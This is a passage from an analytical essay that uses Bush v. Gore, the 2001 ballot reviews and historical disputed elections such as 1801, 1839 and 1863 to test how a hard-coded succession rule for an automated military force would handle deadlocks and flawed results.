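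The majority held that this unequal treatment violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. It reasoned that a state that has granted the vote on equal terms may not then arbitrarily value one person's vote above another's. The majority also objected that some counties had recounted all their ballots while others would recount only undervotes, so a ballot marked for too many candidates might not be re-examined. The Florida order would also have accepted an unfinished count from Miami-Dade.

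According to the majority, seven justices saw constitutional problems that demanded a remedy. Besides the five in the majority, these included David Souter and Stephen Breyer, who agreed only in part. Souter could "conceive of no legitimate state interest" in treating identical marks differently. Breyer agreed that fairness called for a uniform standard, but he rejected the majority's other complaints, partly because nobody had produced evidence that a hand count of overvotes would find more legal votes. He also joined a dissent in which Stevens found no constitutional violation. Stevens compared "the intent of the voter" to "beyond a reasonable doubt", which juries apply every day without a more detailed definition, and pointed out that a single judge would rule on all objections.

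Only five justices supported the remedy of ending the recount. They relied on a federal law under which Congress had to treat a state's choice of electors as conclusive if the state settled all disputes at least six days before the electors met. In 2000 this "safe harbor" date was 12 December, the day of the ruling. The Florida court had said that the state's legislature wanted its electors to participate fully in the federal process under that law. The majority inferred that Florida law required any recount to finish by that date. A fair recount would need a uniform standard, time for judges to review disputes, and tests of the equipment used to separate the undervotes, none of which could happen in the few hours that remained.

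Souter and Breyer would have returned the case to Florida with instructions to adopt one standard and try to finish by 18 December, when the electors were due to vote. The majority replied that a recount running past 12 December would violate Florida's election code.

The majority added that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances", because equal protection in elections raises many complexities. Scholars argued over what this meant. Flanders, in *Bush v. Gore and the uses of "limiting"*, cites a later voting rights case, *Stewart v. Blackwell*, as a sign that lower courts would have to keep asking whether the ruling bound them. According to SCOTUSblog, the ruling established no proposition of law that later cases have followed. Courts can at least try to settle one dispute without settling the next, which a hard-coded succession rule cannot do.

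### Ending a crisis, or choosing a president?

Critics of the ruling object above all that the remedy did not follow from the reasoning. If the problem was that counters used different standards, the natural remedy was a single standard. The majority itself wrote that a desire for speed was no general excuse for ignoring equal protection, and Stevens quoted that line against it. Stopping the count also left existing inequalities in place. Breyer noted that punch-card machines failed to record a presidential vote far more often than optical scanners, which read marks on paper, so voters' chances of being counted already depended on their county's equipment.

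The safe harbor deadline was also less strict than the majority suggested. As Souter explained, a state that misses it loses only its protection from challenge in Congress. Stevens gave the example of Hawaii in 1960, where the acting governor certified the Republican electors in November and a recount began on 13 December. Electors from both parties met and voted. The new governor certified the Democratic electors on 4 January 1961, and Congress counted the Democratic electors' votes two days later.

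Chief Justice William Rehnquist, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, three of the five justices in the majority, also gave a different reason for the result. They argued that the Constitution lets state legislatures decide how to appoint electors, and that the Florida court had departed from its legislature's scheme. In Rehnquist's view, no reasonable person would call it a machine error when a ballot went uncounted because the voter had not followed the instructions. In *The Law of the Land* (2015), the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar infers that these three did not really accept the reasoning of the unsigned opinion that decided the presidency, and that the opinion was in effect the work of the other two, Anthony Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor.

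Ruth Bader Ginsburg, answering Rehnquist, called his reading of Florida's law reasonable and said she might have adopted it if interpreting that law had been her job. But the Florida judges' reading was reasonable too, and she thought federal judges should respect it. This is close to a clear example of law that leaves a question open, since careful judges could read the same statute in two ways and each reading might favour a different president.

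Defenders argue that the ruling ended a crisis that the recount would have prolonged. Some of their best support comes from three Florida Supreme Court justices who doubted the recount before five U.S. Supreme Court justices stopped it. Chief Justice Charles Wells, dissenting on 8 December, warned that four days left too little time for objections and appeals. Justice Major Harding, joined by Leander Shaw, predicted that an impossible remedy would "ultimately lead to chaos". In a later case before the Florida court, one of the dissenters explained that he had thought the recount lacked guidelines and could not finish promptly and fairly.

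But a prediction of chaos is hard to test once a court has acted on it. Ginsburg pointed out that the stay was partly why time was short, and that the Florida court was issuing substantial opinions within 29 hours of hearing argument. She called the majority's view of what Florida could manage an "untested prophecy". Breyer added that the Electoral Count Act of 1887, which Congress passed in response to the Hayes–Tilden dispute, sent any quarrel the states could not settle to Congress, not the Supreme Court.

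The critics seem to have the stronger legal argument. The need for finality is a good reason for somebody to end a dispute, but it does not show that the Constitution forbade six more days of counting. The defenders' case depends on how bad those days and the weeks after them would have been, and on whether the Court stopped a recount that Gore would have won.

### What was on the uncounted ballots

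Florida's public records law let journalists inspect the ballots after the election. Eight news organisations hired the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago to examine about 175,000 uncounted ballots between February and May 2001. Keating (2002), in *Democracy Counts*, describes the study, which he helped to design for the *Washington Post*.

NORC gave its ballot readers, or coders, eye tests and used a questionnaire to exclude political activists. The law did not let the coders touch the ballots, so county officials held them up, and the coders used light boxes to see faint marks. The coders recorded what was on each ballot, for instance a dimple or a chad hanging by one corner, without deciding whether it was a vote. A computer later applied various standards to their descriptions. Three coders independently examined each undervote, but most overvotes had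 only one coder each, because early tests had shown that coders rarely disagreed about them.

The table gives the results Keating reports. When three coders had examined a ballot, he counted a vote if at least two of them described marks that met the standard.

| Ballots reviewed | Standard or method | Winner and margin |
|---|---|---|
| All uncounted ballots in the state | Each county's own standard | Gore by 171 |
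| All uncounted ballots in the state | Chad fully punched out, or limited marks on optical ballots | Gore by 115 |
| All uncounted ballots in the state | Any dimple or optical mark | Gore by 107 |
| All uncounted ballots in the state | One corner of the chad detached, or any optical mark | Gore by 60 |
| All ballots in four counties | Gore's original request | Bush by 225 |
| Undervotes across the state | Florida Supreme Court's order of 8 December | Bush by 430 |
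| Mostly undervotes | The same order as the counties were carrying it out | Bush by 493 |
| None | Certified result | Bush by 537 |

The choice of which ballots to examine mattered more than the argument about dimpled ballots. Gore led under every standard if the review included all the uncounted ballots, and Bush led in each of the partial recounts that Gore had asked for or the Florida court had ordered.

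Both sides had misjudged where their votes were. Gore's lawyers concentrated on punch-card undervotes in southern Florida and argued for counting dimples. But under the most generous standard, undervotes across the state favoured Bush by 300. Bush's lawyers opposed hand counts of punch cards, and then told the U.S. Supreme Court that leaving overvotes out of the recount was unfair. Under the same standard, the overvotes favoured Gore by 885, so Bush might have lost the presidency if he had won that argument and the count had continued.

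Many of the recoverable overvotes were hardly ambiguous. A voter using an optical ballot would fill in the oval beside a candidate's name and then write the same name in the space for write-in candidates. Machines read this as two votes. Under Florida's rules, if the written name did not belong to a qualified write-in candidate, it was ignored and the vote in the oval counted. Some counties routinely counted such ballots on election night, while others rejected them.

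It is therefore hard to say which row of the table gives the lawful result. If every ballot that clearly showed the voter's intent was a legal vote, as the Florida court held, a full review comes closest to the law, and Gore won narrowly. But courts normally decide the claims the parties bring, and Gore never asked a court for a full statewide recount. If the lawful winner is whoever would have led at the end of the proceedings then under way, Bush probably won. Even that is uncertain, because Terry Lewis, the judge supervising the recount, later said he had been considering whether to include overvotes. Bush's lawyers would surely have challenged an order to include them.

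Another difficulty is that the coders often disagreed. On 24,006 ballots that three coders examined, at least one coder saw a vote for Bush or Gore under the dimple standard. The three agreed on 15,884 of these ballots and disagreed on the other 8,122, about a third. Under a stricter standard, which required two corners of the chad to be detached, disagreement on the main type of punch card rose to 43 percent. Republican coders were more likely to see a mark beside Bush's name, and Democratic coders beside Gore's, though NORC had screened them for bias.

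These disagreements could have changed the result. Where exactly two of the three coders saw a vote, Gore had a net advantage of 326, more than any of his leads in the table. His lead of 107 on the dimple standard might have disappeared if all three coders had to agree. It would be odd to say that Florida's voters had chosen a president if the choice depended on whether two coders or three had to see the same dent.

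Some of the evidence had also disappeared. NORC's *2000 Florida Ballots Project* (2015) reported that officials in Orange County could no longer separate all the ballots their machines had rejected on election day. More than 400 of them looked just like ballots the machines had accepted. NORC said it aimed to compare voting systems, not to declare a winner. Tanner and Crenson's *Split decision in Bush, Gore ballot review* (2001), written for the Associated Press, reported two more full-review results, with Gore ahead by 105 votes and by 42, and noted that experts thought margins this small could not be definitive.

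Rehnquist had described the recount as a search for "elusive—perhaps delusive—certainty". He meant this as a reason to stop counting, and the dissenters' reply to that argument is still valid. But his phrase has proved a good description of what a hand count could achieve.

### Two other ways to measure the result

The *Miami Herald* and *USA Today* had published an earlier study in April 2001. Accountants examined 64,248 undervotes and no overvotes, so the study could test the Florida court's order but not a full recount. PBS NewsHour's *Media Recount* (2001) reports that Bush would have won by 1,665 votes if hand counts from seven counties had stood and the remaining counties had counted even faint dimples. If every county had started again using that standard, Gore would have won by 393.

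ABC News' *Vote Analysis* noted that Gore would also have won by three votes under the strict standard that Bush's supporters wanted, while the lenient standard that Gore's supporters wanted would have tripled Bush's lead. The study, like NORC's, found that the court-ordered recount would probably have favoured Bush. But its margin of 1,665 votes differs from NORC's estimates for that recount by more than 1,100. Using different standards or keeping different earlier counts can explain a gap this large, but either could also have changed the winner.

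Both newspaper studies tried to work out what officials might have counted. Mebane (2004), in *The Wrong Man is President!*, instead estimated how many people had tried to vote for Bush or Gore but spoiled their ballots by marking too many names. No recount could have awarded most of these ballots to a candidate. Palm Beach County's "butterfly" ballot, for example, listed candidates on both sides of a central column of holes. Keating found that 8,170 voters there had punched a hole for Gore and another for one of the minor candidates next to him, while 1,668 had done the same with Bush.

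Mebane used the race for the U.S. Senate on the same ballots as a clue. He supposed that some people who marked two presidential candidates were "true voters" who had made a mistake, and that the rest were marking the card at random. True voters should behave in the Senate race like people who marked a single presidential candidate. Random ones should split evenly between the two parties. For ballots with a mark for Bush, the share of true voters is then

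β = P₂(S₂ − ½) / P₁(S₁ − ½)

Suppose that 95% (P₁) of ordinary Bush voters also cast a valid vote for either main party's Senate candidate, and that 85% (S₁) of those chose the Republican. Suppose that the same proportions among people who marked Bush and somebody else are 80% (P₂) and 75% (S₂). Then β is about 0.6, so about six in ten of these spoiled ballots were probably meant for Bush. The same calculation works for Gore with the Democratic Senate candidate.

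Mebane estimated that across Florida, 45 percent of the overvotes with a mark for Bush were true votes, compared with 68 percent of those with a mark for Gore. Many more overvotes had a mark for Gore than for Bush. Counting the true votes would have given Gore a net gain of 35,526. Some counties had scanners that warned voters about extra marks and let them try again. Mebane thought Gore would have won by about 30,000 votes if the whole state had used them.

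The model is crude because it assumes that people who spoil a ballot either share the habits of ordinary voters or have no preference at all. In Broward, people who had marked Gore and others voted for the Democratic Senate candidate at an even higher rate than ordinary Gore voters did. The model does not allow for this, so Mebane adjusted the formula by hand. Still, the estimate would exceed Bush's lead unless it were too high by a factor of more than 60. It is much better evidence of what voters wanted than the margins of 60 or 171 votes are of who won the legal count.

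Like Haworth's estimate of a free election in Louisiana, though, Mebane's figure concerns votes that no honest official could have added to the total. More Florida voters very probably meant to vote for Gore than for Bush, but Bush would probably have won the recount that the Supreme Court stopped. The state's electors depended on who received more legal votes, and the ballots do not settle who that was.

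### The sample rule in the winter of 2000

An automated force with the four-line sample rule would have obeyed President Bill Clinton until noon on inauguration day. For each key date, the table shows what the rule would have done if the count had not changed between then and that noon. In the table, "official certificate" means Florida's final certification, because Florida decided the election.

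| Date | What had happened | Certificate | Whom the force would have obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November | First count, with Bush ahead by 1,784 | None | Next official in line |
| 14 November | Original deadline for county returns | None that was final | Next official in line |
| 26 November | Certification by 537 votes | Bush | Bush |
| 8 December | Florida court orders a recount and adds votes for Gore | Bush, with the totals in dispute | Bush |
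| 9 December | Supreme Court stops the recount | Bush | Bush |
| 12 December | Supreme Court rules | Bush | Bush |
| 13 December | Gore concedes | Bush | Bush |

The rule would have needed careful drafting for the first two dates. The vice president is ordinarily next in line to the president, and in 2000 the vice president was Gore, one of the two claimants. His term ended at noon on the same day as Clinton's, so a well-drafted rule would have excluded him, but a careless one would have given him control of the force.

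From 26 November onwards the rule names Bush, who did become president, and that is a point in its favour. But because the certificate named Bush throughout, the rule would have named him on 8 December, when a state court had just held that the certified totals were wrong, just as it would have on 13 December, when Gore had conceded. If the recount had put Gore ahead and a Florida judge had ordered a second certificate, line 3 would have referred the matter to "the highest court". The drafter would then have needed to say whether that meant the U.S. Supreme Court or the Florida Supreme Court, which normally has the last word on Florida law.

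If the rule's trigger, an "official certificate", had meant the result that Congress declares in January, nobody would have qualified under the rule on any of these dates. Courts and politicians would have had more time, but the rule would have depended on Congress to declare a result.

### Authority that arrives afterwards

Gore gave up his claim the evening after the Supreme Court ruled. "While I strongly disagree with the court's decision, I accept it," he said (*Text of Al Gore's Speech*), adding that he accepted the finality of the outcome. Bush spoke an hour later, and CBS News credited the two speeches, rather than the ruling alone, with bringing finality to the election.

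Hart had described how this can happen in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, where he considers courts that settle unforeseen questions about the most basic constitutional rules. He thought that courts sometimes acquire the authority to settle such questions only after they have ruled and people have gone along with the decision: "Here all that succeeds is success." The later claim that a court always had this power can be a "pious fiction" if the only evidence for it is that the decision worked.

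Hart was writing mainly about countries without a written constitution, and the U.S. Supreme Court plainly had some authority over federal questions in 2000. It was much less clear that this authority extended to ending a presidential count, as the four dissents showed. Acceptance supplied whatever authority the Court lacked. Suber writes in *Hart's Theory of Acceptance* that acceptance can "catch up with" acts that went beyond the authority behind them. For Hart, acceptance consists largely of officials treating a rule as law and citizens acquiescing.

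Acceptance does not always come. Hart mentions a South African dispute over the specially protected clauses of the country's 1909 constitution, including those on the voting rights of non-white people in the Cape. At one time it threatened to divide the country too deeply for judges to settle. Including judges in the decision does not guarantee acceptance either. In his dissent in *Bush v. Gore*, Breyer recalled that the justices on the Electoral Commission had not made its decision legitimate in the public's eyes and had only drawn the Court into a partisan fight.

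On the night of 12 December 2000, nobody could be sure whether the losing side, the officials and the public would accept *Bush v. Gore*. A rule fixed in advance can require an automated force to follow the highest court, but the force must then treat the matter as settled as soon as the judges rule, because it cannot detect whether people will accept the decision.

An automated force might also make acceptance harder to recognise. Suber stresses that acceptance in Hart's sense must be voluntary. If Gore had known that the machines would obey Bush whether or not he conceded, his concession would have been weaker evidence that he regarded the result as binding, because he might have seen no point in resisting. Writing acceptance into the rule, by making the force wait for the loser to concede, would give every loser a veto, including one like Ghiotto's president.

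## When would a fixed rule deadlock?

If an automated force waited for the loser to concede, the loser could deadlock it by refusing, and would have a strong reason to refuse. A succession rule can also deadlock if nobody qualifies under it, which happens when an election ends in a tie and the rule doesn't cover ties. It can deadlock if two people qualify, too, because each holds a certificate that fits the rule's wording.

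If the rule names nobody, the machines could stand idle or keep obeying their last commander. Idle machines would help whoever had other armed followers and leave the country open to attack. Continued obedience would help the outgoing president, who would gain from every week without a result. Programmers might well choose continued obedience without much thought, since most computer systems keep their old settings until somebody enters valid new ones.

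If the rule names two people, the force might split, with each unit obeying the claimant whose certificate reached it first. Human armies can split too, but soldiers' reluctance to fight each other, which Davidson described, helps hold them together. Machines would lack that reluctance unless someone built it in. A designer could avoid a split by making every unit check a single register of office-holders, but then whoever controlled the register could choose the president.

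If the rule requires a signature, an announcement or a vote, whoever controls that act can stop the succession by doing nothing. In Samoa in 2021, for example, locked doors kept a newly elected majority out of parliament on the day it was due to take office. Delay benefits whoever commands the automated forces in the meantime, and it is easier to excuse than a coup because an official can claim to be checking the figures.

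### Thirty-six ballots in 1801

The original Constitution gave each elector two votes for president and made the runner-up vice president. In the election of 1800, Thomas Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, each received 73 votes, while President John Adams, a Federalist, received 65. As the Library of Congress' *Jefferson Victorious* explains, the electors had not distinguished between the two offices on their ballots.

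The Constitution required the House of Representatives to break the tie between Jefferson and Burr, and the winner needed nine of the 16 states. But many Federalists preferred Burr. On the first ballot, on 11 February 1801, Jefferson carried eight states and Burr six, while Maryland and Vermont were evenly divided, according to Americana Corner's *The House of Representatives Chooses Thomas Jefferson*. The rule for breaking a tie had led to a second deadlock, and Adams's term would end on 4 March.

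Some Federalists considered passing a law to put an interim officer in charge of the government. According to the Library of Congress, Jefferson warned that if they tried, the middle states would arm and a convention would reorganise the government. On 15 February he wrote to James Monroe, the governor of Virginia, that if the Federalists had been free to pass such a law, "they would certainly have prevented an election". Discerning History (2013) reprints the letter.

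The House chose Jefferson two days later, on the 36th ballot, after James Bayard, a Federalist and Delaware's only representative, stopped opposing him. The Library of Congress credits a deal in which Jefferson's supporters agreed to protect Federalist programmes and officeholders, though Jefferson later denied promising this.

Jefferson was not a neutral witness to Federalist motives, but his reasoning would apply to any party that expected to like the interim officer, because that party would have less reason to let the House finish. His threat was credible only because the state militias answered to governors like Monroe. If an automated force had been bound to obey Adams until the House chose a president, the Federalists could have waited past 4 March at much less risk.

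### The Clerk who skipped New Jersey

In December 1839 the U.S. House could not begin its work. *Ballot Battles* (Foley 2024), a history of disputed American elections, traces the problem to New Jersey, which had elected six representatives the year before in a single statewide vote. The Whigs, then the Democrats' main rivals, clearly won one seat. The other five depended on returns that officials in two towns had failed to seal or sign properly.

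Two Whig county clerks rejected those returns, and that put the five other Whig candidates ahead. The Whig governor certified these five under the state's broad seal, which gave the "Broad Seal War" its name. New Jersey's secretary of state, a Democrat, sent Congress a certificate for the five Democrats.

New Jersey's five seats seemed likely to decide which party controlled the House. Hugh Garland, the Clerk of the House, was a Democrat who had won his post by 106 votes to 104. When he called the roll on 2 December, he skipped New Jersey. Members objected, and he refused to continue while they were objecting. The House could not decide who held the seats until it had a quorum, and Garland maintained that it had no quorum until he finished the roll.

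After three days John Quincy Adams, a former president who was now a Whig congressman, took the chair. No rule allowed this, but the Democrats accepted it to avoid anarchy. Adams thought the five certified Whigs should be able to vote on their own seating. On 10 December the House overruled him by 114 votes to 108. Four of the Whig claimants and four of the Democratic ones took part in that vote, although not all eight could have been entitled to.

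The next day the House decided, by 122 votes to 118, that no claimant could vote, and then finished the roll without New Jersey. On 13 December a motion to seat the Whigs failed on a tie of 117 to 117. The Democrats now had a chance to elect a Speaker, but their South Carolina members helped elect a Whig, Robert Hunter. The House eventually gave the five seats to the Democrats.

Adams succeeded because the other members put up with him, and he kept their trust partly by letting votes go against his own party. A machine that accepted instructions only from properly chosen officers would have had no basis for accepting his. This could have mattered when people in the galleries hissed at Adams and a South Carolina congressman threatened to ask the president for troops to keep order. The House had no Speaker, so it is unclear whose request an automated force could have treated as coming from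 the House.

### Posner's path through January 2001

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, defended *Bush v. Gore* on the practical ground that without the ruling, the dispute could have run into January and left the country with no agreed president. *A Legal Recounting*, a critical review in The Nation of Posner's book *Breaking the Deadlock*, sets out the steps he feared: two sets of Florida electors, a fight in a divided Congress, and an acting president from some way down the line of succession.

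If Gore had won the recount, Florida would very likely have had two sets of electors. Governor Jeb Bush had certified his brother's electors on 26 November. Point of Order's *President Hastert and Other Symptoms of a Constitutional Crisis* (2016) calls it virtually certain that both sets would have voted on 18 December if the Florida courts had found for Gore by then. Gore's electors could have attached the court's judgment to their votes, or perhaps a certificate from the state's attorney general, a Democrat.

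Republicans in the Florida legislature were also preparing to appoint Bush's electors themselves. They relied on an 1845 federal law that let a legislature do this if the state had "failed to make a choice" on election day. The Florida House approved a Bush slate on 12 December, and the state Senate was ready to do the same the next day, according to Election Law Blog.

But Gore would first have had to win the recount, and NORC's study of the ballots suggests that Bush would probably have won the one the Florida court ordered. The Nation also stresses that the crisis would have ended if any step in Posner's chain of events had not happened.

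If Gore had won, the dispute would have moved to Congress. Republicans controlled the House, and the Senate was split 50–50, with Gore able to break ties as vice president until 20 January. Two rules in the Electoral Count Act of 1887 might have applied. One was the safe harbor for disputes that a state had settled by 12 December. The other required Congress to count the list of electors that the governor had certified if there were rival lists and the two houses disagreed about them.

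Democrats would have relied on the Florida courts' decision. Republicans would have replied that the courts had missed the safe harbor date, so the governor's list prevailed. The Act assigned nobody outside Congress to choose between these arguments. Point of Order concludes that a Gore victory in the Florida courts would probably have led to deadlock.

Point of Order is more convincing here than The Nation's reviewers, who expected Bush to prevail because both houses would have had to agree to reject his electors. That protection applied when Congress received a single list of electors from a state, and Congress would probably have received at least two from Florida.

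The count might then have stopped at Florida, because the Act barred Congress from going on to the next state until it had dealt with the objections. Or Congress might have finished the count without Florida's votes and then disagreed about what counted as a majority. Gore had won 267 electors, a majority of the 513 from outside Florida but not of all 538. The phrase "the whole number of Electors appointed" was as unclear in 2000 as in 1876. In the worst case, Gore, as presiding officer, would have announced his own victory while the House elected Bush.

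At noon on 20 January, Clinton's and Gore's terms would both have ended. Under the Twentieth Amendment, the vice president-elect acts as president if no president has been chosen in time. If there is no vice president-elect either, Congress may decide by law who acts as president. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 names the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate (usually the majority party's longest-serving senator), and then cabinet members.

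Posner went further down this list than seems likely. *Recount Crisis Could Have Left Summers in Charge* (Hemel, 2005) reports that Posner assumed Speaker Dennis Hastert, a Republican, would not take a temporary job that legally required him to give up his seat in Congress. Strom Thurmond, the 98-year-old president pro tempore, would have faced the same choice. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright was ineligible because she was not a natural-born citizen. That left the Treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers.

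But Point of Order reports that a well-informed source said at the time that Hastert was ready to serve. During the recount, National Review (2000) described Hastert as the person most people expected to become acting president, though it suggested the job might go to Bush instead.

Posner conceded that his scenario was "conjectural" but saw a "real and disturbing potential for disorder and temporary paralysis". Farnsworth (2001), in *To Do a Great Right, Do a Little Wrong*, quotes these remarks and replies that long uncertainty is not the same as instability. Farnsworth saw no apparent danger of a junta, riots or a collapse of civil order in 2000. That seems right for a country whose soldiers could guard public buildings and wait for the politicians to settle the matter, but an automated force under the four-line sample rule could not have waited past noon.

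If "official certificate" in the sample rule meant the result that Congress declares, a halted count would not have caused a deadlock, because line 2 would have applied and the machines would have obeyed Hastert. But if Gore had announced his own victory while the House elected Bush, two official documents would have named different people. Point of Order finds four plausible answers to who would then have held the president's powers: Bush, Gore, Hastert or nobody.

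Under line 3, the machines obey whomever the highest court recognises. Posner thought that by January the Supreme Court would probably have refused to hear the dispute as a political question. In that case, the rule would first have identified two people and then left the machines waiting for a ruling that never came.

Humans have sometimes escaped such a deadlock by going outside the rules, as Adams did in 1839. Point of Order's *Nobody for President* (2016) discusses the work of the law professor John Harrison, who thought Congress might have to find "an extra-constitutional solution to a problem the Constitution cannot solve". He believed Congress had done this in 1877 by creating the Electoral Commission.

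### The case for a complete rule

Defenders of fixed rules can reply that all these deadlocks came from gaps in the rules that a good drafter could have filled. A rule can always produce a name if it ends with a default, such as a long line of acting presidents or a draw by lot. It can avoid naming two people by ranking the possible certificates. Nobody can hold it up indefinitely if every trigger has a deadline after which the default applies.

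Foley makes this argument about 1839. He praises Adams but thinks the House should not have had to depend on the character of whoever stepped forward. He would have preferred a nonpartisan Clerk with a clear rule, such as provisionally seating anyone with a certificate under the state's official seal. The House could then have taken its time investigating the election.

A provisional rule separates who acts now from who won, which may take months to determine. The Twentieth Amendment does the same when it lets somebody act as president "until a President shall have qualified". The distinction is sensible for an automated force, because control of the machines depends only on who acts now.

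A later case suggests that a provisional rule works only if the majority cannot set it aside. In 1984 Indiana's secretary of state certified a Republican, Rick McIntyre, as the winner of a congressional seat by 34 votes. The Democratic majority in the House voted 238 to 177 to leave the seat empty while a committee investigated. McIntyre's lead grew to 418 votes when the state finished its recounts the following February, but the House did its own count, found that the Democrat, Frank McCloskey, had won by four votes, and seated him. Under a hard-coded version of Foley's rule, McIntyre would at least have held the seat until the House decided.

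Congress can also fill gaps once it knows where they are. It took ten years after the Hayes–Tilden dispute to pass the 1887 Act, and it rewrote much of that Act in December 2022 with the Electoral Count Reform Act. The table draws on the current law in the U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022), the older text in Justia's *1997 U.S. Code* (1997), and the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024).

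| Question | Law in 2000 | Law since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Which electors must Congress accept? | Those confirmed by a timely state decision or, if the houses disagree about rival lists, those the governor certified | Those on the governor's timely certificate, or on a replacement that a court orders before the electors meet |
| Who decides questions of federal law about a certificate? | Not stated | Federal courts, with a fast route to the Supreme Court |
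| Can a legislature appoint electors after election day? | Yes, if the state "failed to make a choice" | No, though a state may extend voting after a catastrophe under a law it already has |
| How many members must sign an objection? | One senator and one representative | One-fifth of each chamber |
| Do missing electors lower the majority needed? | Not stated | Yes, if a state appoints too few, or if both houses find that its electors were not lawfully certified |

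These changes would have resolved most of Posner's scenario. If a court had ordered a certificate for Gore's electors before 18 December 2000, that certificate would have replaced the one for Bush's electors. Otherwise, Bush's would have stood. The legislature could not have added its own slate, and Congress would have had a single list to count. This is good evidence that drafters can learn from a deadlock, but the changes came 22 years later, and only after another disputed count in January 2021.

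Some lawyers doubt that one Congress can bind a later one on how to count electoral votes. If they are right, majorities in both houses could still change the procedure on the day of the count. A hard-coded rule would avoid this weakness of ordinary statutes.

Virginia has a default that will always produce a name. In the November 2017 election for one seat in its House of Delegates, a recount put the Democrat Shelly Simonds ahead of the Republican David Yancey by a single vote. The next day three judges awarded Yancey one more ballot, on which the voter had filled in both candidates' ovals and drawn a line through Simonds's. This tied the candidates at 11,608 votes each.

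State law called for a draw by lot. On 4 January 2018 one election official put each name into a film canister, and another drew a canister from a bowl. Yancey won, which gave the Republicans a 51 to 49 majority instead of an even split. Simonds conceded a few days later, when the new session opened, and there was no violence.

### What a default rewards

A complete rule seems able to prevent a permanent stall, but a default outcome also gives whoever it favors a reason to cause a temporary one. If Congress had failed to finish counting the electoral votes in January 2001, the Republican Speaker of the House would have become acting president, so House Republicans could have gained the presidency for a time by refusing to agree. Gore's power to break ties in the Senate would also have ended at noon on 20 January, giving them another reason to wait.

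The 2022 law closes some routes to a stall, but a party can still gain from one under the law's default rule. If Florida's governor refused to certify any electors in a race like that of 2000, state courts could readily order the governor to sign, according to Derek Muller, a legal scholar cited by the Congressional Research Service. But if the governor defied the order until the electors had met, and Florida therefore appointed nobody, its electors would no longer count towards the total. With the numbers from 2000, one party would have gained from this whichever rule Congress had picked. Under the 2022 law, Gore would have become president with 267 votes out of 513. If the majority had been fixed at 270, the House would have chosen the president, very probably Bush.

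Foley's provisional rule has a similar effect. If the House had applied it in 1839, five more Whigs would have joined a chamber tied at 117 to 117. The Whigs would have controlled the House with the votes of men who the House later decided had lost, and would have had a large say in that decision. A governor who knew about the rule beforehand would have had more reason to certify his own party's candidates, whatever the towns' ballots showed.

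Not every politician takes such an advantage. In Massachusetts in 1839, Governor Edward Everett, a Whig, was up for re-election against the Democrat Marcus Morton. If neither won a majority, the choice would pass to the legislature, whose lower house the Whigs controlled. Morton had exactly the 51,034 votes he needed, but only if officials counted the town of Westfield, whose return lacked a seal. Everett supported counting it and lost the governorship by one vote. Foley finds no equivalent case in American history of a candidate in a major statewide election giving up a victory so easily within reach, so a drafter should not expect many candidates to act as Everett did.

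A drafter could make the default less tempting, for example by having an acting president serve for two weeks with narrow powers rather than for months with full powers. A default that neither party wanted would give both a reason to finish the count. A draw by lot favours neither party in advance, but it still appeals to a candidate who is about to lose. Yancey was one vote behind after the recount, so persuading the judges that there was a tie raised his chances from almost nothing to one in two.

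This also shows how a dispute can move to whether the default applies at all. Simonds asked the judges to reconsider the ballot that had created the tie, and the state elections board postponed the draw until they had refused. The argument was over whether the election had really ended in a tie, not how to draw a name, and it depended on a stray line on that ballot.

The same problem would have arisen with the acting presidency in 2001. The Twentieth Amendment applies if a president "shall not have been chosen" in time. Point of Order notes that if Gore and the House had each declared a winner, both parties could have agreed that somebody had been chosen and disagreed only about who it was. On that reading, Hastert would have had no claim. The 1845 law on states that "failed to make a choice" raised a similar question in Florida, where people had voted on election day but could not agree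 on the result. Under the present law, lawyers could still argue over whether a state has "appointed" electors if its voters have chosen but its governor has certified nobody.

A drafter can end most of these arguments by tying the rule to a single visible act, but whoever performs that act can then decide whom the force obeys. One such act is the presiding officer's announcement of the vote in Congress, which the U.S. Code's section on counting votes (2022) calls "a sufficient declaration of the persons, if any, elected". An automated force could be built to act on that announcement and apply the default if it had not come by noon, so it would always have exactly one person to obey. The presiding officer is normally the vice president, who in January 2001 was Gore. He could have made the force obey him by announcing his own victory, or obey the Speaker by staying silent.

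Choosing a more trustworthy official would help only while that official stayed trustworthy. After their losses in the 1862 elections, during the Civil War, Republicans feared losing control of the House. In March 1863 they gave its Clerk, Emerson Etheridge, the power to leave off the roll anyone whose credentials did not show a regular election. They expected Etheridge, a Tennessean who supported the Union, to use this power against their opponents. But by December he had turned against President Abraham Lincoln's policies and planned to exclude 16 members the Republicans wanted to seat.

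Foley recounts that Lincoln told his allies to have Etheridge "carried out on a chip" if necessary, and promised to have soldiers ready. When the House met on 7 December, Etheridge left out the 16, but he allowed the remaining members to vote on restoring them. The Democrats had hoped he would rule that motion out of order. The Republicans won 94 to 74, and Lincoln did not need the soldiers. If he had sent an automated force to the Capitol instead, the sample rule would not have stopped it, because under line 1 the machines obey the sitting president.

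## When would a fixed rule lock in a flawed result?

A complete rule, with a default for every gap, always names somebody, but it may name the wrong person. Ordinary elections sometimes install the wrong person too. Soldiers, judges and officials can then refuse to cooperate, and a later parliament can change the law that caused the mistake. Lock-in removes both remedies, and it happens in four steps:

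1. The rule gives a clear answer, so there is no deadlock to make anyone stop and think.
2. The answer rests on a bad trigger. Somebody may have forged a return, or a trivial defect such as a missing seal may cancel a whole town's votes.
3. Nobody who enforces the answer can decline to do so.
4. The winner gains control over amendments to the rule, or over the officials who will operate its triggers next time.

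An error can become entrenched if it reaches the fourth step, but one that stops at the third lasts for one term. For example, if an automated force had followed the governors' certificates in 1877, Tilden would have become president because one Oregon elector was a village postmaster, but voters could have removed Tilden four years later.

### One town's seal

Marcus Morton won a majority against Governor Everett in the Massachusetts election of 1839 only because the legislature counted Westfield's unsealed return. The law did not clearly favor Morton. Three of the 13 members of the committee that examined the returns, including its chairman, argued that the state constitution required the legislature to reject Westfield's. A machine that applied the requirement literally would have left Morton without a majority and probably kept Everett in office, an error that would have lasted one term.

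Hardly anyone doubted that Westfield's votes were genuine. Foley quotes a member of the state house who refused to deprive a town of its vote "merely for form's sake". Everett wrote in his diary that the legislature should accept the return, "although its admission costs my election". The state senate voted 29 to 10 against excluding Westfield, and the house agreed the next day. It may have helped that Everett had already served four terms.

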